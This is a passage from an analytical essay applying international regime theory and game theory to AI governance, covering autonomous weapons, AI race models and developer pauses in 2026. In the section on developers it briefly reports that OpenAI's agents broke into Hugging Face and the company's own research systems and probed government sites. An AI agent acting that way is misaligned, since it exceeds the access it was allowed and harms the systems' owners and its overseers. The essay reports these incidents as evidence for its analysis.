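Rittberger and Zürn tested the ranking on a data bank of East-West disputes from six separate years between 1946 and 1985. They classified each dispute by type and by how the two sides dealt with it. The contingency coefficient, a measure of association that is zero when two classifications are unrelated, was above 0.5. They call this strong support for the ranking but describe the test as preliminary.

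They then studied five subjects in detail.

| Subject | Type of conflict | Dispute in the open from | Regime from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution of the Baltic Sea | Means | Late 1960s | 1974 |
| Military openness in Europe | Means | Mid-1960s | 1986 |
| Access to West Berlin and its status | Good valued by comparison | 1948 | 1972 |
| Trade between the two German states | Good valued for itself, mixed with one valued by comparison | 1948 | 1966 |
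| Working conditions of foreign journalists | Values | Late 1960s | None by 1989 |

The dispute over journalists is the best evidence for the ranking. The researchers picked all five subjects believing that each had a regime, and they were wrong only about this one. The Baltic case also supports the ranking, because the states around the North Sea, which the Cold War did not divide, arrived at a similar regime for a similar problem. This suggests that the problem mattered more than the hostility between the blocs.

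The other cases fit less neatly. Trade should have been the easiest subject, but it took 18 years, much longer than the Baltic. Rittberger and Zürn explain that closer study showed the trade dispute had become mixed up with the one over Berlin. That may be true, but it leaves them without a pure example of the easiest type. They also describe both conflicts over means as easy and quick to settle, although military openness took about two decades. A single value conflict cannot show that value conflicts generally resist regulation. They acknowledge that the case studies are not a rigorous test and that the typology still needs testing outside East-West relations.

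One of their findings is that rules on military openness, which required advance notice of exercises and allowed inspections, succeeded because neither side wanted an accidental war. Analysts often assume that states will cooperate on trade or technical matters before they cooperate on security, but these rules dealt with security directly. States may therefore still be able to cooperate on an AI problem that involves their armies.

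### A test, and whaling as a trial of it

A dispute is probably about values if it would continue even if the parties agreed on all the relevant facts and the party that gave way received a fair payment for what it lost. Agreement on the facts should settle most disputes over means, and payment should settle most disputes over who gets what.

The test can give a false result when the parties care only about relative gains, because payment fails in that case too. It therefore helps to also ask whether they would still object if they were not rivals. A party may also refuse money as a bargaining tactic, and people with different values may disagree about which payment is fair.

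Whaling shows how the test works. The International Whaling Commission grew out of a 1946 treaty whose stated purpose was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Its members shared an aim and needed to manage a common-pool resource. In 1982 they voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Supporters of the moratorium argued heavily from uncertainty about how many whales were left, and the decision called for a review by 1990.

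The commission's scientists then developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales could be caught without the stock declining, even if the population estimates were wrong. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow a commercial catch. Some of the remaining disagreement was about facts and trust, since the Soviet Union had falsified its catch reports for decades. Better inspections could have addressed that part of the disagreement. But Australia and several other governments opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were.

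Bargaining, like science, failed to settle the dispute. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have let Japan, Norway and Iceland hunt limited numbers of whales for ten years under the commission's control, but the members could not agree on it. One side would accept only a catch of zero, which made it hard to negotiate a number. In 2018 Japan again asked the commission to allow hunting of abundant stocks and lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

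Interests partly explain Japan's position, because its officials worried that a ban on whaling would set a precedent for fishing. They explain the opposition much less well, since most of the governments that voted against Japan had no whaling industry to protect and were not competing with it for whales. The dispute therefore passes the test fairly clearly. It also began as a different kind of problem, and changed because many governments changed their minds between 1946 and 2018 about what they wanted from whales.

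### Designs for lasting disagreement

Rittberger and Zürn thought it more realistic to regulate how states behave while they disagree than to expect them to resolve all their conflicts. Several designs attempt this, and each works only under certain conditions.

The most modest response to such disagreement is to agree on a few things that everybody rejects. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, cites an AI example, the 2024 agreement between the leaders of China and the United States that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such agreements are easiest to reach when nobody wanted to do the forbidden thing anyway, so they may change little. They can still be valuable if they make a later change of policy more embarrassing.

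States can also accept that each will apply its own rules at home. Rittberger and Zürn predicted that if East and West formed a regime for journalists, each side would promise only to treat foreign reporters no worse than its own. Such a regime would not have made reporting in Moscow freer. This mutual recognition also fails when an activity crosses borders, or when people object to it wherever it happens, as opponents of whaling do.

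Another possibility is a procedure that keeps the parties talking. The Helsinki accord of 1975, a broad agreement between East and West, led to follow-up conferences at which governments could raise the treatment of journalists again. By 1988 they had written more detailed rules, but practice had not changed much. Talks without a deadline favor whoever prefers the status quo, and voting rules can add to that advantage. The whaling commission needs a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits, and since 1982 this requirement has protected the opponents of whaling. If no rule exists yet, a demand for consensus lets opponents block one.

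Negotiators can separate a value conflict from matters on which they might agree. The Helsinki accord covered military openness and journalists in separate parts. The military part eventually grew into a regime, even though the part on journalists did not. But separating issues gives up bargaining power. West Germany secured undisturbed deliveries to West Berlin by linking them to trade that East Germany needed. Linking also has limits. Japan dropped its formal objection to the whaling moratorium after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, but then continued whaling under an exemption for scientific research.

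The last option is to wait for norms to change and try to speed the change. Britain, Australia and the United States all had whaling industries before they came to oppose whaling. But nobody can schedule such a change, and it can be reversed. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines negotiated a treaty in 1997 without several of the major military powers, hoping that the stigma against the mines would spread. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

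### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving the strike. States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had already reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

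In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. The treaty's 128 members met in Geneva a month later. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations there, but members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block the proposal.

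Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have two years to do so, and the experts will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. Human rights groups had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

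Part of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about facts. The Red Cross warns that armies have difficulty predicting and limiting what these weapons will do, which makes it harder to follow the laws of war. Those laws require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. If trials showed that an autonomous weapon met these requirements more reliably than soldiers do, the objection would be much weaker. The worry that nobody will be held responsible for unlawful killings is mostly about means, because governments that agree somebody should be responsible could write a rule specifying who.

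Other objections would remain regardless of the results of any trial. Someone who believes a machine should never decide to kill a human being has no reason to change their mind when the machine becomes more accurate, and no payment would fairly compensate them. The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, not only unpredictable ones.

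The deadlock in Geneva probably owes more to interests than to this moral disagreement. The five governments that voted against negotiations have very different political systems and are unlikely to share an unusual view of human dignity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States want a freer hand to develop the weapons. States also judge their weapons against those of other states, so a country with advanced weapons loses more from an equal ban than one without them. Restraint by its rivals might make up for that loss. If Russia would accept limits that verifiably applied to the United States too, its refusal is not about values. Nobody knows whether it would, because such limits are hard to verify. Inspectors would have trouble telling whether a drone could attack on its own after a change of software.

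This diagnosis affects which design to choose. Moral pressure may persuade undecided governments, but it is unlikely to move Russia. The supporters could write a treaty in a forum without a consensus rule, as the opponents of landmines did, and accept that the main military powers would stay out. Inside the convention, they might do better to negotiate separately on problems where rivals share an aim. No major power wants autonomous systems to start a war by misreading an exercise, so rules on notification have a better chance than a general ban. Such rules would leave the moral question open, though, and do little for people targeted by these weapons once a war has begun.

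### What AI models may say about politics

The dispute over AI models closely resembles the earlier dispute over foreign journalists. Rittberger and Zürn contrasted the socialist states' managed flow of information with the free flow that liberal democracies wrote into their constitutions. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. The US Constitution makes it hard for the government to dictate political content to private companies, though courts have not settled how far it protects a model's output.

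Governments disagree about some facts that researchers can measure, such as how much a chatbot changes its users' opinions and whether a particular model favours one party. Interests also matter, since rulers want to stay in power, developers want access to foreign markets, and no government wants a rival to influence its citizens through a popular model. A government that objects to a foreign model only because it comes from a rival is acting on interest rather than principle.

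Even if everybody agreed that a given answer about a protest would change the minds of 2% of readers, some governments would see this as a reason to suppress the answer, and others would see it as ordinary political debate. A payment would not settle the matter for anyone who believes that citizens have a right to read the answer. Hasenclever and colleagues report that the East-West data supported a related hypothesis that states find it hardest to cooperate on questions of political freedom and participation.

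Mutual recognition suits this dispute better than it suits whaling, because a developer can run different versions of a model in different countries. Each government could promise to hold foreign models to the same rules as domestic ones. Developers would gain some protection from arbitrary bans, but users in a country with strict censorship would gain nothing. The arrangement also becomes harder to maintain when people can download a model and run it anywhere, because the model keeps its political training.

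Governments could also leave aside what a model may produce and agree only on how to identify AI-generated content. A World Internet Conference report recommends common international standards for digital watermarks and content authentication, and China began to require labels on AI-generated content in September 2025. A label does not commit anyone to a view about the content. But the report also proposes a shared international database to trace such content. If governments could use it to find out who asked a model to write a political leaflet, they would argue about free expression again when designing the database.

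### How much catastrophic risk to accept

The choice between faster and safer AI development is partly a clash of values, as people often describe it, but differences over facts and interests can produce the same disagreement. Suppose faster development would save 10 million lives by bringing new medicines forward, but would add a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive, or 8 million expected deaths. Suppose also that the country hosting the developer has 4% of the world's population but gets half of the benefit.

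| Whose lives count, and at what risk | Lives saved | Expected deaths | Worth going faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive, 0.1% | 10 million | 8 million | Yes |
| Everyone alive, 0.2% | 10 million | 16 million | No |
| Everyone outside the host country, 0.1% | 5 million | 7.7 million | No |
| Everyone alive and 5 billion future people, 0.1% | 10 million | 13 million | No |

Two governments that disagree only about whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.2% have a factual dispute. The third row shows a conflict of interest. The host country saves 5 million of its own people at an expected loss of 0.3 million, while everyone else loses more than they gain. Sharing the medicines would resolve the conflict. If 9 million of the lives saved were in the rest of the world and 1 million were in the host country, both would save more lives than they expect to lose.

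Better estimates and shared medicines would not settle whether to count future people. Some people also reject the whole calculation because they think nobody may gamble with others' lives without their consent. They would still object if the risk fell to 0.01%, even though the policy would then save more than twelve lives for each expected death.

A government may also accept the risk only because it fears that a rival will get ahead. The World Internet Conference complains of a "zero-sum game mindset" and says that some countries treat AI as a key resource for strategic competition. A government with this fear might give future generations the same weight as its critics do. It would show this by slowing down if its rival verifiably did the same.

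States cannot handle this dispute by each following their own rules, because a catastrophe would also harm countries that had not accepted the risk. A shared minimum is more promising. In the example, even a government that counts only people now alive would refuse to go faster if the risk were above 0.125%, since expected deaths would then exceed 10 million. At a risk of 1%, it would agree not to go faster with those who count future people and those who insist on consent, and none of them would have to give up a principle.

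Governments' differing interests reduce the overlap between the risks they would accept. A host government that considered only its own population would accept a risk of up to about 1.6%. If only 1 million of the people saved lived in its country, its limit would fall to about 0.3%, so sharing the benefits could also bring governments closer together on safety. The larger obstacle is that nobody can say with confidence whether a given AI project carries a risk of 0.01% or 1%, so governments that agreed on a limit could still argue about every project that might exceed it.

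### Claims of a global consensus

The World Internet Conference is more optimistic about shared values. It argues that "People-Centered and AI for Good" is a broad foundation for global consensus, because nearly all governments want to protect human dignity, improve people's lives and keep technology safe. It cites UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and the UN's Global Digital Compact as support.

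Its own evidence is less encouraging. It says that countries interpret safety thresholds, regulatory principles and ethical standards differently and have no common red lines for AI. Only 6 of the 40 countries in one survey had signed all five main international declarations on AI safety, and 118 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in none of seven major governance initiatives.

The low participation may not reflect a difference in values. The report attributes it partly to rich countries dominating the agenda, and a government that had no say in a declaration may still agree with all of it. States that sign or vote for the same measure may also hold different values. For example, the 163 states that voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons agreed to start writing rules, which is easier than agreeing on what those rules should forbid.

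General principles attract wide support because they leave open what to do when two of them conflict. A government that censors models to protect social harmony and one that forbids such censorship can both call their policies people-centred. Similarly, East and West both endorsed a wider flow of information at Helsinki in 1975, but some Eastern governments went on restricting foreign reporters much as before.

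## The incentives behind the categories

Companies and governments can want the same thing from AI and still not get it, because the best choice for each may depend on what the others do. Whether two frontier developers would slow down if they trusted each other depends on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival holds back. As with the two fisheries described earlier, we can't tell whether they would slow down from the category of the problem.

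### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other's mirror them.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 in one version, 2 in the other | 1 |

If a developer gets 4 by racing alone, it does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if neither had raced. This is a collaboration problem, a two-player form of the prisoner's dilemma that the ten states faced over safety research.

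If racing alone yields only 2, a developer that expects its rival to slow prefers to slow too, because slowing together yields 3. It still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. This is an assurance problem, which game theorists often call a stag hunt. Let p be the chance that the rival slows. Slowing then yields 3p on average, and racing yields 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is better when 3p is more than 1 + p, which is when p is above 50%.

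One game gradually becomes the other as the payoff from racing alone rises. At a payoff of 2.5, a developer must be more than 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does better by holding back too. The required confidence approaches 100% as the payoff approaches 3, and above 3 no level of confidence is enough.

Credible information is enough to solve the assurance problem, because a developer that can see its rival slowing will slow as well. In the collaboration problem, a developer that sees its rival slowing knows that it can safely race alone, so an agreement also needs penalties. Suppose a developer that races alone has a 50% chance of getting caught and then loses 4. The expected penalty of 2 reduces its payoff from 4 to 2, which turns the collaboration problem into the assurance problem. The developers would still have to trust each other. Slowing would be the best choice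 whatever the other developer does only if the penalty also applied when both raced, and penalties are unlikely to be enforced once everyone has broken the agreement.

Barrett describes treaties that work this way. When members restrict trade with outsiders, each country wants to join if enough others do, even though the problem the treaty addresses remains a prisoner's dilemma. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows how sensitive the result is to the payoffs. In its model, countries that contribute to a collective good trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else. If outsiders cannot retaliate, a single collective good can produce four different games. In the table, a country saves 5 by not contributing.

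| Gain from charging tariffs as the only member | Loss avoided by joining when all others have joined | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Nobody (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 8 | 3 | Some countries (chicken) |
| 3 | 8 | Everybody or nobody (coordination) |
| 8 | 8 | Everybody |

In a game of chicken, a country joins if few others have joined and stays out if most have. If outsiders can retaliate, the game can only be a prisoner's dilemma or an all-or-nothing game, and even in the latter, staying out is safer for a country that is unsure what the others will do. Barrett and Dannenberg also ran an experiment in which groups voted on whether to link trade to the collective good. When a single vote was enough, groups attempted the link more often but also failed more often. Requiring a majority large enough to make joining worthwhile led to fewer attempts but better results overall. A coalition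 that planned to withhold advanced chips from countries outside an AI safety agreement would therefore do better to recruit enough members before it began.

### What each game asks of a regime

The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished collaboration problems from coordination problems in 1982. Lisa Martin later added assurance and suasion problems. Hasenclever and colleagues explain that each of the four types needs a different kind of regime, though scholars accept Martin's two additions less widely than Stein's two types.

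In a coordination problem, the parties mainly need to make the same choice. Suppose two governments want a common format for reports of AI incidents. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both use its own format, 2 if both use the other's, and 0 if the formats differ. They may argue at length about whose format to use, but once they have chosen, neither gains by switching alone. States have faced similar choices over radio frequencies and standard weapons for NATO. A regime for such a problem needs little enforcement, because a state gains nothing by secretly departing from a shared standard. If it departs openly, it is probably protesting the terms.

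Collaboration problems require rules that define cheating precisely and procedures to discourage it, often with an international organization to gather information on compliance. In assurance problems, the regime mainly needs to help states communicate, as in the arrangements by which the superpowers tried to prevent an accidental war. Even in assurance problems, states can fail to cooperate if one wrongly believes that the other wants to exploit it or doubts that the other will act sensibly. When the stakes are high, a state with such worries may be reasonable in not cooperating, which is the safer choice.

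A suasion problem has a stable outcome that satisfies one party and leaves the other aggrieved. The aggrieved party can only offer rewards or make threats. Australia is roughly the aggrieved party in relation to the countries that host frontier developers. The upstream/downstream problem has the same lopsided incentives.

Mitchell uses these distinctions to predict what states will put in their treaties and how well they will comply. He expects states to care least about monitoring in coordination problems, and to write more careful monitoring rules for collaboration and upstream/downstream problems. He also expects them to favor sanctions in collaboration problems and rewards in upstream/downstream ones. He predicts that compliance will be best in coordination problems, worse in collaboration problems and worst in upstream/downstream problems.

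The payoffs explain this order. A government that abandons a shared reporting format loses immediately. A developer that cheats on an agreement to slow down gains 1, but loses 2 if its rival responds by racing. An upstream country that is paid 14 to require containment costing 8 can save the 8 by cheating. Because the harm falls elsewhere, it loses only the payments, and only if someone notices. Poor compliance with treaties that use rewards would therefore be weak evidence against rewards, since states tend to use them on the hardest problems.

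Mitchell treats incentives as only one part of problem structure, along with capacity, information and norms. He also concedes that even the clearest distinctions from two-player games are hard to apply to many parties with mixed motives. An AI agreement could easily contain a reporting format, a limit on training and a promise to protect countries without developers, and each would need its own kind of enforcement.

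### Rational design

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal try to predict design from a longer list of features. They assume states design institutions deliberately to serve their own ends. A problem can be difficult because the parties are tempted to cheat, they disagree about which deal to choose, many actors are involved, or the parties are uncertain about something important.

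They separate three kinds of uncertainty, all of which occur in AI. A government may be uncertain about a rival's behaviour, such as whether it is secretly training a model; about the state of the world, such as whether a model of a certain size would be dangerous; and about the rival's preferences, such as whether it wants safety or dominance. A European ban on American beef from hormone-treated cattle involved all three. It was unclear whether Europe wanted to protect its consumers or its farmers, and at first nobody was sure whether the hormones were harmful. Labels would have let shoppers decide for themselves, but governments doubted that anyone could check whether the labels were accurate.

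Their conjectures about three aspects of design are as follows.

| Design choice | When states should choose more of it | When they should choose less |
|---|---|---|
| Broad membership | They disagree about how to divide the gains | They are tempted to cheat or unsure of one another's preferences |
| Centralization | They are numerous, tempted to cheat, or uncertain about behaviour or the state of the world | |
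| Flexibility | They are uncertain about the state of the world or disagree about how to divide the gains | They are numerous |

Strict entry conditions help when states are uncertain about one another's preferences, because a state that accepts them reveals something about what it wants. Larger groups have more ways to balance one member's losses against another's gains. A central body can save effort, since ten states that checked one another separately would need inspection arrangements for 45 pairs. States that do not know how a deal will turn out want to be able to adjust it, but renegotiation becomes slow when many states are involved.

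The designers of an agreement to slow AI development would face conflicting incentives in making these choices. The temptation to cheat and doubts about rivals' aims are both reasons to keep the group small. But the agreement would not restrain a developer left out of it, and if that developer raced, the members could lose the benefit they hoped for. Members would also want the flexibility to revise a limit on training as they learned which models are dangerous, but Koremenos and colleagues point out that flexible rules do not reveal what others are doing. A developer could use a revision to legalize what it had already begun.

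Their approach assumes that states care enough about future dealings to make cooperation possible. They measure the temptation to cheat by how much the future must count for cooperation to last. In the collaboration problem, a developer that races gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. Cooperation can last if each round counts for at least a third as much as the one before. If the payoff from racing alone were 10, each round would have to count for at least 78% as much. Cooperation could not last if the winner's lead became so great that there were no later rounds, as some people expect of a sudden breakthrough in AI.

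The conjectures predict what states will choose, which may differ from what works, and researchers have tested them on treaties in other fields.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and it chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works properly. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is worth no more to it than a disaster.

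In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. But half the time it would have won anyway, and its AI is now slightly more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both took full precautions, which makes this a collaboration problem.

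If the maximum capability is 2, skill matters more and cutting corners buys a smaller advantage. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

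Less enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. But adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With a maximum capability of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one rival.

The most surprising result is that teams have less reason to neglect safety when they cannot see how close the race is. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

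This is compatible with the advice that credible information solves assurance problems, because the two claims concern different information. The model concerns information about how capable a rival is, while solving an assurance problem requires knowing whether the rival will slow down. An inspector could in principle report on restraint without revealing capability, though this may be difficult in practice. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also undermine the trust that agreements need.

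The model simplifies heavily by assuming that teams choose their safety level once, cannot make agreements and compete to reach a single finish line. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) think companies may instead compete perpetually to stay ahead. They also point out that a company entering a market late can learn from the leader's mistakes, so the advantage of being first may be small. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

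They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, and four of them correspond to the numbers in the two-developer example. In the assurance version, each of the following changes alone reduces the trust that a developer needs from 50% to 33%:

- Both slowing pays 4 instead of 3 (shared upside).
- Slowing alone pays 0.5 instead of 0 (low exposure).
- Racing alone pays 1 instead of 2 (low advantage).
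- Both racing pays 0.5 instead of 1 (shared downside).

The fifth factor is trust. When one company visibly trusts another, the other has a reason to reciprocate, so trust can reinforce itself, and distrust can spread in the same way.

Fewer of these changes help in the collaboration version. Raising the payoff for slowing alone to 0.5 achieves nothing, since racing is still better whether the rival races or slows. Making mutual racing worse helps, but it creates another problem. If mutual racing paid −1, a developer that was sure its rival would race would prefer to slow and take 0. This is a game of chicken, which favours whichever developer can convince the other that it will never stop. Fear of catastrophe could therefore lead a frightened developer to give way to a reckless one, rather than lead both to cooperate.

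*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma and harder to coordinate than nuclear arms control, partly because civilian and military uses are hard to separate and compliance is hard to verify. These difficulties are real, but one of the framework's five conditions is that defecting pays more whatever the others do, which is the point in dispute. The paper's main empirical case is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But armies trying to defeat each other have much less to gain from mutual restraint than companies that would share the consequences of a disaster. Dasdan describes the paper as preliminary, and it does not show that the payoff from racing alone exceeds the payoff from slowing together.

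### What the developers did in 2026

Nobody can observe these payoffs directly, but developers' behaviour offers some evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

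A developer that expects its rivals to race will race in both games, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so this change does not prove that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. The new condition also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes more care when it is further ahead. The change suggests that Anthropic did not expect others to follow its example, but we cannot infer from it what Anthropic would do if they did.

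Several developers later paused some work without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models until it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

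These pauses cost money, and they show that a developer will sometimes stop even if its competitors continue. But neither game predicts that a developer would slow down alone for the sake of cooperation. The simplest explanation is that the companies were protecting themselves. OpenAI's agents had broken into its own research systems, and continuing might have led to more damage, lawsuits or regulation. If such risks make slowing down the best choice whatever rivals do, there is no cooperation problem while those risks last. OpenAI's condition for resuming fits this explanation, because it concerned the company's own safeguards and not its rivals' actions.

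The best evidence for an assurance problem came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right". Askell and colleagues expect trust to grow in this way, with one company moving first and another promising to follow.

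A sceptic would say this was cheap talk, meaning statements that are easy to make and commit nobody to anything. A developer that intends to race also wants its rivals to slow. In the collaboration problem, it would get 4 instead of 1 if its statements persuaded them to. Even in the assurance problem, a developer already set on racing gets 2 instead of 1 if its rival slows. Honest and dishonest developers therefore have reason to publish the same essay and send the same replies.

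Requiring developers to give something up when they make the statement would not necessarily help. In the collaboration problem, a dishonest developer gains 3 by persuading its rival to slow, while an honest one gains only 2, so the dishonest one would give up more to seem trustworthy. A useful signal has to take more from a dishonest developer than from an honest one. Evaluators could provide such a signal if they would notice a developer racing and were free to tell its rivals. Suppose they notice early enough for the rival to race too, which leaves the dishonest developer with 1. If their chance of noticing is above one in three, racing yields less than 3 on average, and slowing becomes worthwhile even with the payoffs of the collaboration problem.

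Amodei's first proposal could therefore make his second more realistic, but only if the evaluators watch the pace of development as well as the safety of individual models. They should also reveal as little as possible about how capable each company's models are, since Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that close rivals who know how close they are will cut corners on safety. Self-regulation in other industries suggests that the evaluators would need official support too. Askell and colleagues report that an inspection body set up by the US nuclear power industry did better than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator could punish plants that failed.

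Developers outside the arrangement are a further difficulty. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. If one racing company is enough to spoil the benefit for the rest, each developer has to trust all its rivals. With three rivals that are each independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is 51%, which is just enough to justify slowing down in the assurance problem. With four rivals the chance is 41%, and a developer should race even if it would gladly slow down if the others did.

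## What environmental treaties show about structure and design

States have signed enough environmental treaties for researchers to compare their results. *Regime design and cooperation* (Castro 2013) draws on a database of more than 1,190 multilateral agreements. If problem structure matters, regimes that faced easier problems should have achieved more, and researchers have tested this prediction several times. If the fit between design and problem also matters, each design should work best on the kind of problem it suits, but researchers have hardly tested this.

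### Malign and benign problems

Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues ran one of the two main statistical comparisons, the Oslo-Seattle project, and published it in 2002 as *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*. *Explaining regime effectiveness*, CAS's summary of research that Underdal led in Norway, notes that some cooperation may succeed because the problem was easier or because the people tackling it were better equipped.

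The project scored each problem from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), according to how the parties saw it. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022) explains that a problem is benign when the parties want the same thing and becomes more malign as their preferences diverge. One study it reviews described ozone depletion as benign for the European Community. Another described salt in shared rivers as malign because upstream and downstream states found it hard to compromise. Underdal's score also accounted for asymmetries and cleavages between the parties.

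The researchers also scored uncertainty, meaning how poorly people understood the problem, and problem-solving capacity. Capacity combined the institutional setting, the distribution of power, and the skill and energy of the leading negotiators, so it depends partly on design and partly on who is negotiating.

They studied 14 regimes, two of which (satellite communications and nuclear non-proliferation) were not environmental. They split the regimes into components and into periods before and after major changes, which gave 44 cases, of which 37 were usable. They measured success by how far behaviour had changed compared with what would have happened without the regime, and by a harder standard, how close the regime had come to the collective optimum, where no party can gain more without another losing.

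Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal describe a way to score regimes against the harder standard. Suppose states would dump 100 tonnes of waste a year without a regime, the optimum is 20, and they actually dump 60. The regime has cut dumping by 40 of the 80 tonnes needed to reach the optimum, so it scores 0.5. A regime can therefore change behaviour a good deal and still score poorly.

*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) reports a 95% chance of significant or major improvement in behaviour when a high-capacity system dealt with a well-understood problem that was not malign. The chance was 11% when a low-capacity system faced a malign problem under high uncertainty.

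These odds do not measure the effect of structure alone, because capacity also differs between the two situations, and with only 37 cases they are imprecise. Malignancy alone was not critical, although the team had expected it to be the main obstacle. The sharp drop came when a problem was both malign and poorly understood. That is discouraging for AI, where rivals disagree about both the risks and who should bear the burden of reducing them.

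The scores came from researchers who already knew how each regime had fared. Knowing that a treaty had succeeded may have led them to rate the problem as easier than it looked to the negotiators. Hindsight would then partly explain the association between benign problems and success.

### The International Regimes Database

Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn published the other comparison, *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes*, in 2006. Their International Regimes Database covers 23 regimes, divided into 92 elements. Castro gives the example of the regime on air pollution that drifts across Europe, which has six elements, including separate ones for its protocols on sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Two experts independently coded each of 80 elements and one expert coded each of the other 12, answering more than 200 questions per element. This produced 172 observations, but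 most elements appear twice, so the database holds much less independent evidence than 172 separate cases would.

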